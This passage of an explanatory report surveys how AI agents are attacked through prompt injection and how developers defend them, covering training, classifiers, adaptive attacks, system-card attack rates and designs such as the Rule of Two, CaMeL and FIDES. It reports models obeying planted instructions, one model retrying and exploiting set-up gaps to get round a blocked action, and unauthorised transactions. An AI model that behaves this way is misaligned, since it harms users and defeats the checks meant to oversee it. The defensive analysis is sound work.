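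Records of real work also suggest that the benchmark overstates how much people can delegate. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of its 2-to-4-hour research tasks by themselves, up from 23% in March. For tasks of 4 to 8 hours, the share was 35%. The share also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for code that runs finished models. These are OpenAI's own figures, and the company warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

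In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that the 80% horizon on the company's real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. He is a commentator using a few months of one company's records, so the slower growth is less certain than the low success rates.

### Proposed causes

Developers and benchmarks mostly reward average success. This is well documented for benchmarks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) notes that tests of computer-use agents mainly report a single run. A single-run average doesn't show whether an agent is steady or erratic, so it gives developers no reason to prefer a steady one.

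Training may have the same bias, but this is conjecture because the laboratories keep their methods private. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained for calibration and safety, both of which improved, and focused less on consistency, but they acknowledge that they can't confirm this.

The study found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. One conjecture is that larger models are less consistent because they can solve a problem in more ways. Another possible explanation is the scoring formula, which can make a weak model look consistent because it nearly always fails. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time on every task scores 0.64 for outcome consistency, while one that succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.04. Testing the conjecture would require comparing models that have the same success rate.

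Sensitivity to wording is a known weakness of agents. In the study's tests, GPT-4o rewrote each request in five ways meant to preserve its meaning, with the typos and abbreviations of a hurried user. Several models did clearly worse on GAIA when given the rewritten requests. The researchers suggest that a slightly different reading of an open-ended question can lead an agent to run an entirely different web search, but they did not test this. Wording also can't explain why an agent gives different results for identical requests.

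Weak self-assessment is equally well established, at least when researchers ask the agent for a numerical rating. An agent that can't recognise a doubtful case has no reason to stop and ask the user, so weak self-assessment probably lets mistakes through, although it doesn't cause them. The study did not measure how many failures better self-assessment would have prevented.

### Would enough capability make agents reliable?

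One could object that reliability needs no separate attention, because a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it can correctly report full confidence every time.

In an appendix to their paper, Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only as accuracy approaches 100%. Current models are far from that on realistic tasks, and they expect this to continue because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. Until models get there, two agents with equal accuracy can differ in ways that matter. If an agent always fails on the same identifiable tasks, its developer can fix those failures or keep the agent from attempting those tasks, but neither is possible if the failures change from run to run.

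*One Success Isn't Reliability* supports this reply with results from newer models. Four models had a better single-run score than GPT-6 Astra, but only one had a better record over 20 runs.

Still, the objection is stronger than the reply suggests. If an agent's average success rate *a* is at least one half, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2*a* − 1)². At a 60% success rate the minimum is 0.04, which guarantees almost nothing, but at 90% it is 0.64, and at 95% it is 0.81. The minimum consistency therefore rises substantially well before the success rate reaches 100%. The point about harder benchmarks is also weaker for everyday use, because tasks such as clearing an inbox don't get harder when researchers write a new test.

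However, high accuracy does not limit how severe the remaining failures are. An agent that handles each email correctly 99% of the time would have an outcome consistency of at least 0.96 but still mishandle about two messages in an inbox of 200. The user may never notice if those are newsletters, but one could be a message from her landlord. Rabanser and colleagues therefore want stricter requirements for agents that act without review. An agent that lists messages to delete can have the same error rate as one that deletes them itself, but do much less damage, provided that the user reads the list.

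## How well trained models and filters resist attack

The reliability tests by Rabanser and colleagues involved no attackers. When a hostile email or web page reaches an agent, the user depends first on two defences. Developers train the model to give outside text less authority than the user's request, and they add classifiers, which are separate models that label text or actions as acceptable or suspicious. Both defences judge what a text means or what an action is for, so both sometimes make mistakes. Their value depends on how rare those mistakes are and how easily an attacker can cause them.

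### Training the model to discount outside text

An instruction hierarchy ranks the parties who may direct the model. The developer's standing instructions usually come first and the user's request second, while text from emails, web pages and other tool outputs comes last. The model learns this ranking from examples of conflicting instructions, each paired with a response that follows the higher-ranked party. In one such conflict, a user might ask for a kettle while a product review contains an instruction to buy a gift card. The harness doesn't enforce the ranking when the agent runs, so the ranking holds only as far as the model has learned it.

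Preference training teaches the same lesson with pairs of answers. The model receives a context *x* that contains a planted instruction. The good answer recommends a kettle, and the bad one adds the gift card. A common method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(good | *x*) / π₀(good | *x*) ) − log( π(bad | *x*) / π₀(bad | *x*) ) ] )

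Here π is the probability that the model gives an answer, π₀ is the same probability before this training, σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β limits how far the training moves the model. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely than before and the bad one less likely. SecAlign was trained this way, and it sent even more unrequested emails than the Llama model it came from. The model learns which answer to prefer in the contexts that the training pairs cover, and it may generalise badly to others.

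Reinforcement learning can supply a steady flow of new attacks. In outline, a round of training goes like this:

1. An attacker model writes planted text for a page or email.
2. The agent attempts the user's task with that text in its context.
3. A grader checks whether the agent completed the task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.
4. The agent receives a reward for completing the task without obeying the planted text.

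The reward has to cover both resisting attacks and completing the user's task, because an agent could otherwise learn to resist attacks by ignoring every email. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on testing and risks published with the model, describes training of this type against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. The model's rate of resisting GPT-Red's indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79% of test queries, which cut the failure rate to about one eighteenth of its earlier level.

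OpenAI's models do even better against direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. Astra resisted 99.99% of these. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the previous generation also rarely failed against direct attacks, but failed more often when the attack arrived through tools and outside content. Indirect attacks are probably harder to resist because the planted text is mixed with material the agent needs for its task.

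In another test, OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and a simulated message board that contained instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but the difference between the models is large.

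Developers can also train a model to recognise when it should ask the user for approval. Astra receives a confirmation policy that lists when it must do so, for example before some purchases. OpenAI tested the policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. The policy reduced the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Astra still made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the relevant tests and disclosed data in 4.5%.

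Training against one attacker may not protect a model from another. OpenAI wrote half the prompts for its jailbreak tests, where users try to get forbidden help from the model, with an attacker it had not used in training. The card mentions no such check for the GPT-Red injection results. Training against planted instructions also did little to protect GPT-5.2 when Choi and colleagues gave it forged facts.

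### Screening inputs and actions

An input classifier scores how suspicious an email, a web page or other outside text is. If the score exceeds a threshold, the harness can remove the text, stop the task or warn the user. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more ordinary messages.

False alarms are a serious problem because attacks are rare. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 emails, ten of which contain attacks. A filter that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary emails would catch nine attacks and raise about 100 false alarms. A user who had to review every warning would soon start dismissing them without reading them.

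The Frontier Model Forum lists classifiers for a model's inputs, outputs and activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. A classifier that reads activations could, in principle, detect that the model is about to obey a planted order even if the order looks harmless. Developers can also mark outside text so that the model can tell where it came from. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes how Microsoft uses this technique, called spotlighting, alongside its Prompt Shields filter.

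An input classifier often lacks the information needed to identify an attack. It may receive only the email, without the user's request or any record of what she approved, which is why filters did so badly on false claims of authority. A warning can also come too late. TechRadar reported a 2026 case in which an email made the agent Manus do something harmful before Manus alerted its user. The flaw has since been fixed.

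An action classifier works at a later stage, allowing or blocking a tool call that the agent proposes before the harness executes it. It usually receives some of the context along with the call. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has added such a classifier for coding agents. OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review, which uses a second model to judge certain commands that would run outside a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running code.

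Screening actions makes the attacker's wording matter less. A large payment to a stranger looks odd however the email requesting it is worded. But the harmful action may closely resemble the one the user wanted. An order for a kettle from a dishonest seller looks much like an order from an honest one. The shopping attacks of Wang and colleagues worked best when the attacker's goal was close to the user's request. A second model that reads the same forged record as the first may reach the same false conclusion.

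OpenAI tested whether its models would try to get around a refusal after Auto-review had blocked an action. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of cases it exploited a gap in a badly configured set-up. Astra never tried to circumvent the refusal. OpenAI built the test after finishing Astra's training, so the model had not trained on it. The company warns, however, that a clean result in one test does not establish that a model will respect every restriction.

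The quality of safeguards matters more than their presence. Anthropic tested its browser agents against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The rate was 7.6% with the company's original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The original safeguards therefore did very little for this model, and users had no way to see that.

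### Fixed attacks, contests and adaptive attackers

Researchers test these defences in three main ways. AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces that Choi and colleagues used, includes ready-made attacks in the data that the agent reads. It measures how many tasks the agent completes with and without an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. The task scores are necessary because an agent that refused all work would never fall for an attack.

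Testing models against the same set of known attacks lets researchers compare them on equal terms, but the tests become easier as developers learn what is in them. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models score near the maximum. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, covered only known attacks on connectors, the links between ChatGPT and other services. A high score on such a test shows that a model resists old attacks, but attackers can write new ones.

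Public contests bring in people who are trying to win. In LLMail-Inject, contestants wrote emails to make a simulated assistant send a message against its user's wishes, and they could revise their attempts. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tried injections from this contest on Llama and SecAlign without success, but the contestants had written them for a different target. Replaying saved contest entries on another model is a fixed test, because the contestants don't revise them for that model.

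Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, runs contests and turns the results into benchmarks. It worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming (red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws). A summary by hugobowne in *Prompt Injection Robustness* describes 19 scenarios and gives results for different numbers of attempts. It reports that the attacker succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and almost never even within 100 attempts.

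An adaptive attack is a harder test because the attacker, who may be a person or a program, revises the text to beat a particular defence. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe programs that rewrite an attack after each failure, learn from rewards which wording works, or search through many variants. Their own attacker, which forged quotations from the user, also rewrote its emails after each failure.

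*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) showed why defences need adaptive testing. The researchers attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, including special prompts, extra training and filters. Most had reported attack success rates near zero. They used general methods: reinforcement learning, automated search, human attackers, and gradient descent, which uses a model's internal calculations to work out which changes to the text would help the attack. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences.

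The defences had looked strong because their developers had tested them mostly with attacks that were not designed to defeat them. The paper is a year old, and its success rates do not apply to later models with newer safeguards, but its criticism still holds for any score obtained by replaying old attacks.

Results also vary with the agent's task. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, every attack failed, even with 200 attempts and no safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

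### Figures from the 2026 system cards

The table below gives more recent results. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the first two from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5. The third comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The rows for Opus 4.8 and Astra come from VentureBeat and OpenAI.

| Model | Attacks | What the rate counts | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
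|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark of indirect injections | One attempt | Not stated by Schneier | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same | At least one success in 15 attempts | Not stated by Schneier | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser attacks, 129 scenarios | Success across the scenarios | On | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser attacks, 129 environments, reasoning on | Each attempt | Off | 31.5% |
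| Claude Opus 4.8 | Same | Each attempt | On | 0.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan contests | At least one success in 15 attempts | On | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect attacks by GPT-Red | Each query | Not stated | 0.21% |

Opus 5 and Astra both have a Gray Swan score for 15 attempts, but the table does not rank them against each other. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so the two tests must differ in their attacks, settings or version of the model. Comparisons within one card are safer. The rate for 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5 in Anthropic's card, and from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra in OpenAI's.

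Astra's two results also suggest that it resists its training partner better than it resists outsiders. Fifteen independent attempts with a 0.21% chance each would succeed at least once about 3.1% of the time, well below the 8.5% in the Gray Swan test. The scenarios differed, so this is weak evidence. The Gray Swan attacks came from contests held up to April 2026, five months before Astra's release, so attackers who could practise on Astra itself might do better.

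The zero success rate for browser attacks also deserves some caution. If attacks fail in all of 129 randomly chosen scenarios, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% at the 95% confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/129)). Attackers also do not choose scenarios at random. The result is very good, but it does not support the headline's suggestion that the problem may be solved.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claims that Opus 5.5, the newest model in the series, resists prompt injection better than Opus 5. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is more cautious, saying that the model does "similarly or better" on every injection test reported. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

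Google's models are harder to assess because, according to VentureBeat, the company's model card for Gemini 3 gives no absolute attack rates. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark covering Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, attackers succeeded against such models up to 92% of the time. That figure does not measure how well Google's later models resist attack.

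### What repeated attempts add up to

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a defence stops 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

The measured rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts.

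| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Prediction if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

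This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Repeated attempts in one scenario face the same model, request and tools. If the first ten fail, the scenario is probably hard to attack, and the next ten will probably fail too. The average can therefore stay well below the prediction even after 100 attempts.

This unevenness makes the repeated-attempt score look reassuring, but it also helps an attacker who can choose the scenario. The next table compares three hypothetical agents, each with an average attack success rate of 1% per attempt.

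| How the weakness is spread | Attacker gets a random scenario and 100 attempts | Attacker picks the weakest scenario and tries once |
|---|---|---|
| Every scenario has a 1% success rate | 63% | 1% |
| One scenario in 10 has a 10% success rate, and the rest have none | 10% | 10% |
| One scenario in 100 always succeeds, and the rest never do | 1% | 100% |

The third agent has the best score after 100 attempts but is the worst choice if attackers know its weakness. They might find that it resists every attack in emails but obeys one kind of calendar invitation, and then send only that kind. A user needs to know about the worst common scenario as well as the average. VentureBeat similarly distinguishes the share of attempts that succeed from the share of environments where at least one attempt succeeds, and calls the second the harder measure. Even if few attempts succeed, an agent can still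 be compromised at least once in most environments.

Attempts can also depend on each other in the attacker's favour. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so his tenth attempt may be better than his first.

An attacker can also subscribe to a popular agent himself, connect it to his own mailbox and try different emails until one works. He then sends the user only the email that worked, so a limit on suspicious emails per sender would not stop him. He can't be certain of success, because his mailbox won't match the user's exactly and the developer may notice a customer who keeps attacking his own agent. But Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's emails often worked unchanged even on models from other companies, and two users' copies of the same agent are far more alike than two companies' models.

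### Falling rates and rare failures

Developers regard the lower attack success rates as real progress. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and found this more exciting than any of its other scores. There is a good economic case for his view. Suppose a fraudster sends the same email to 100,000 agents. If the success rate drops from 5% to 0.2%, he gets 200 victims instead of 5,000 and his income falls by 96%, while each failed email still gives someone a chance to report him. If an attack costs more to prepare than it earns, most criminals will turn to something else, much as better spam filters made crude scams less profitable.

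Critics reply that blocking most attacks is not enough. In his 2025 post on the lethal trifecta, Willison wrote that stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security, since attackers will look for the other 5%. A database that keeps commands and search terms separate leaves no such gap. PYMNTS describes even a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

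The disagreement is partly about which attacker to fear. A fraudster who writes to everyone faces something like the average user's agent, so a lower average attack success rate directly reduces how often he succeeds. Someone who wants one company's bank details can study its agent, choose the weakest route and practise first, so the published averages are a poor measure of that company's risk.

The size of the loss matters as much as the attack's success rate. If a successful attack on a shopping agent costs the user 40 pounds, a 0.2% success rate means an average loss of 8 pence per attempt. At the same rate, the average loss for an agent that can empty an account of 50,000 pounds is 100 pounds per attempt, because about one attempt in 500 takes the whole account. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers not to rely on detection alone, and to set limits on the agent's tools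 and actions that no text in its context can override.

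## Designs that limit what a deceived agent can do

An agent that reads enough email will probably follow a malicious instruction at some point, however well its developer has trained it. Engineers can prepare for this by setting limits in ordinary software, which works the same way even when the model has been deceived. If the mail service doesn't allow the agent to send email, nothing an attacker writes can make it do so. OpenAI similarly advises businesses that controls on what an agent may do must remain effective when the agent is mistaken.

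A reference monitor is a check that every request must pass through, that the program it controls can't alter, and that is small enough for people to verify. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) takes these requirements from a 1972 study for the US Air Force and uses them to compare defences for agents. Processors have a related safeguard that marks part of memory as data, so that code an attacker has placed there won't run. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) points out that language models have no reliable equivalent, so the checks have to be outside the model and be combined with isolation and separate privileges.

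### Least privilege for an inbox and a kettle

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its current task needs. Clearing an inbox and buying a kettle need different access, so a developer could assign them to separate agents and limit each agent's access to what its job requires.

| Limit | How it applies to the errand | What a deceived agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tools | The inbox agent can read and archive, but can't send, forward or open links | Archive the wrong message, or give the user a false summary |
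| Separate accounts | The shopping agent can't open the mailbox, and it orders through an address that the user keeps for shopping | Give her home address to a dishonest shop |
| Spending cap | The shopping agent pays with a card that holds 40 pounds | Waste the 40 pounds |
| Sandbox | Its browser runs on an isolated machine with no saved logins or personal files | Damage or leak whatever is in the sandbox |
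| Reversible actions | "Delete" moves a message to a folder that keeps it for 30 days | Hide an urgent message until the user looks for it |

Giving email access and the payment card to separate agents helps most, because text in an email then can't reach the agent that holds the card unless the user passes it on or the agents share a memory. The limits also have to be stored where the agent can't edit them. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could rewrite the files that held their own instructions, so a rule in one of those files would have done little to limit them.

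A user can undo archiving, but not an email the agent has already sent. A developer can therefore let the agent archive freely and reserve strict controls for sending, paying and disclosing. If the user also wants the agent to answer her sister, the mail tool could accept only her sister's address.

Some of these limits are already in use. The Frontier Model Forum describes a "logged out" mode, in which an agent browses without the user's credentials, and connectors that let the user grant one-time access to sensitive information. Some developers also stop agents from automatically opening web addresses that aren't already in a public index. This prevents attackers from leaking stolen data by writing it into a new address, as EchoLeak did.

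### What the Rule of Two forbids

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the lethal trifecta into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrusted inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three in the same session must not run on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to find another reliable way to validate them. The rule covers more than data theft, because "change state" includes deleting files and placing orders.

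Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that has all three properties. The developer could remove A by accepting mail only from trusted senders, or remove B by keeping the assistant away from sensitive data. The developer could also restrict C by allowing the assistant to send new emails only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. Restricting sending is the most practical option for the user's inbox, because she wants the assistant to clear strangers' messages too, and the inbox itself is private.

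An agent buying the kettle resembles another of Meta's examples, a travel assistant that searches the web and has access to the user's details. The assistant asks for confirmation before it makes a reservation or pays a deposit. It visits only web addresses that trusted sources have returned, not ones it has constructed itself.

The rule leaves much to the developer's judgement. Archiving a newsletter changes state, so the rule, read literally, would require the user's approval for every message archived. A developer would probably exempt archiving because the user can undo it, but the protection then depends on whether the developer has correctly judged which changes are harmless. A new session also needs to start without untrusted text, because a poisoned memory would bring that text back into the context.

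Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege. The rule does not cover the agent's own mistakes or false information in its answers. Meta acknowledges that it fits some popular uses badly, such as background work where stopping to ask would defeat the purpose.

### CaMeL, one email at a time

The Rule of Two treats an agent as a single unit. If the agent is instead split into one model that reads and another that plans, it can read hostile mail and send messages in the same session. Willison proposed this in 2023 as the "dual LLM" pattern. A privileged model plans the task and can use tools, but never sees outside content. A quarantined model reads the outside content but has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's answers under labels such as "summary 1", which the privileged model can use in its plan without reading the answers.

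*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a gap in the pattern of separating a privileged model from a quarantined one, and proposes a system, CaMeL, to close it. An attacker can't give the privileged model orders but can get the quarantined model to return a false value, such as the attacker's email address in place of a colleague's. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and checks that record before it acts.

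In an example from *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025), a user asks her agent to find Bob's address in her latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The privileged model sees only this request. It writes a short program, roughly as follows:

```
message = latest_email()
address = quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?", message)
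send_email(to=address, text="Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It fetches the email and tags it as outside content.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and has to return something in the form of an email address. If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, nothing happens, because this model has no tools and the program has no line for forwarding. The model may still be fooled into returning the attacker's address.
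4. The interpreter tags the address as derived from the email.
5. Before it runs the last line, the interpreter checks the policy for sending. If the address is one that the user's policies treat as trusted, the reminder goes out. If it isn't, the system can ask her.

The attacker can no longer choose what the agent does. He can only supply a wrong address, which the check should catch. The check's importance depends on the task. If the policy let the agent write to anyone, the attacker would receive a harmless reminder in this case, but a private document if the user had asked the agent to send one to Bob.

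The design also benefits privacy. The company that runs the privileged model never sees the email, and the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer.

### Information-flow control

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s. The software labels each piece of data, copies the labels to anything derived from it, and checks them against a policy before an action takes effect. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) develops the method for agents in general and describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft.

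Labels can record who may read a piece of data and who could have influenced it. When the agent combines two pieces, *x* and *y*, the labels combine as well:

- readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)
- writers(*x* and *y*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

Suppose a user and her accountant may read her bank statement, and the user and her sister may read an email from the sister. Only the user may read a summary of both documents, and both the bank and the sister could have influenced it. Two policies then cover most attacks. The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision is based on trusted data. It may send data only to people who are permitted to read it.

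Applied naively, these policies would stop most useful work. Nobody can trace which words in the context led a model to its output, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. Once the agent had read one email from a stranger, every later decision would count as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted content from the planning model, which sees only a variable name, much as in the dual LLM pattern. The planner can have a quarantined model answer questions about the hidden text, and can limit the answer to yes or no or a short list of options. The label also records how much information an answer could carry, so a policy can accept a yes or no where it would reject free text.

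For example, a user asks her agent to read her last three emails and add a calendar entry if one of them requests a meeting. The planner asks the quarantined model whether there is such a request and receives only "yes". It then has the quarantined model put the details into a variable, and passes the variable to the calendar without reading it. CaMeL writes its whole program in advance, but the planner in FIDES chooses one step at a time and can react to such answers.

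Labels should also help against the forged records that Choi and colleagues studied. The software labels the body of an email as a whole, so a fake second email inside it stays untrusted and hidden from the planner, however convincing it looks. The planner receives only the real sender field. This works as long as whoever set up the labels put them in the right places.

### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

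Researchers have tested most of these designs in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence, and that none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL also used almost three times as many tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for.

FIDES's security measures reduced task completion more. Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on GPT-4o and compared it with a basic agent, which they tested with and without the same policy checks. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

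| Simulated workplace | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack (team chat) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The unprotected agent fell for 152 attacks. With the checks on, neither FIDES nor the basic agent fell for any, according to the researchers' review of the cases that AgentDojo scored as successful attacks. On average across the four workplaces, FIDES completed 50% of the tasks, the basic agent with checks 42% and the unprotected agent 84%. Part of the drop occurred because GPT-4o often confused the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

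The perfect score against attacks may overstate how well the design would work in practice. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A real developer doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use, and may mark an unsafe field as trusted.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed. They also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks secrets. For example, CaMeL labels a variable as secret when a line that depends on a secret changes it. If the program skips that line because the user's bank balance is high, the variable stays public, even though its unchanged value reveals that the balance is high. They built their own agent and proved mathematically that its labels spread correctly. It completed about as many banking tasks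 as CaMeL did with its checks off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, according to Li, Wen and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *AgentDyn*, adds 60 tasks that all require this, in shopping, software projects and daily life. The tasks include helpful instructions from outsiders, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. Two of the defences tested, Progent and DRIFT, allow some adjustment. Progent checks every tool call against rules that a language model writes and updates during the task. DRIFT makes a plan at the start and uses a second component to judge departures from it.

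| Defence | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Attacks succeeded, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attacks succeeded, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |

CaMeL fell for none of the attacks, but this means little because it also completed none of the tasks. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to its fixed program, which can't include steps that the agent discovers only during the task. They also told all the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so CaMeL couldn't handle doubtful steps in its usual way. SecAlign, the specially trained version of Llama, completed 55.0% of the tasks and fell for 9.0% of the attacks without any outside limits. Li and colleagues consider that a better balance for practical use.

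Li and two coauthors on *AgentDyn* also helped build DRIFT, so its good results are not independent evidence. Their earlier paper, *DRIFT* (2025), reported the same weakness in CaMeL. On the six AgentDojo tasks that need a changing plan, CaMeL completed none and DRIFT completed 17.8%.

Narisetty and colleagues also object that researchers have tested these designs mostly against fixed sets of attacks, the method that had made filters look strong before adaptive attackers broke them. They ran Progent on a small open model and tried to trick the component that writes Progent's rules. Progent had cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and their adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The agent also completed fewer tasks, down from 45% to 27%, and made about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Narisetty and colleagues work for a start-up that builds this kind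 of protection, and describe their result as one preliminary data point from a single hand-written attack.

### Steering an agent within its own plan

Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect in this way, because the planner is not allowed to see the screen and must prepare for everything that could appear on it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write programs with about 40 branches per task, compared with about 4 in AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks.

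An attacker can't add a step to such a plan but can mislead the agent about which branch applies. Most plans for the web include a branch for dismissing a cookie notice. Foerster and colleagues demonstrated this attack, which they call branch steering, by putting a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent followed its plan, clicked the notice and landed on the attacker's site.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) reports that branch steering attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against one with separate models for planning and reading. The paper's system, COBRA, adds limits to every branch of the agent's plan before the agent opens a page. In the branch for cookie notices, for example, the agent might be allowed to contact only the shop's own site. The software enforces these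 limits on outgoing web requests and tool calls, because it can't tell from a click alone what the click will do. COBRA reduced the attacks' success rate to 0%, and on tasks without an attack, the agent kept 97% of the two-model design's performance.

That zero is partly due to how Zingrillo and colleagues defined a successful attack. They counted an attack only if its action violated the limits in force at that moment, which are the same limits COBRA enforces. If the limits allow a payment of up to 40 pounds to a certain shop and a false review leads the agent to buy the wrong kettle there, the attack would not count as successful.

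### What a perfect check would still let through

None of these designs prevents false information from misdirecting a permitted action, such as an order for the wrong kettle. The agent has to learn from someone which kettle is good, and reviews may be dishonest however the software labels them. A quarantined model that reads a dishonest review may recommend the reviewer's product, and the order then passes every check. CaMeL also doesn't aim to stop attacks that only change text, so a hostile email can still distort the summary that the user reads.

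Limiting an answer to yes or no doesn't help when a wrong one-word answer is enough for the attack to succeed. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's travel refund example, the quarantined model could believe the false approval and answer "yes", and a policy that accepts such short answers would release the money. The agent would still need to check the company's own records.

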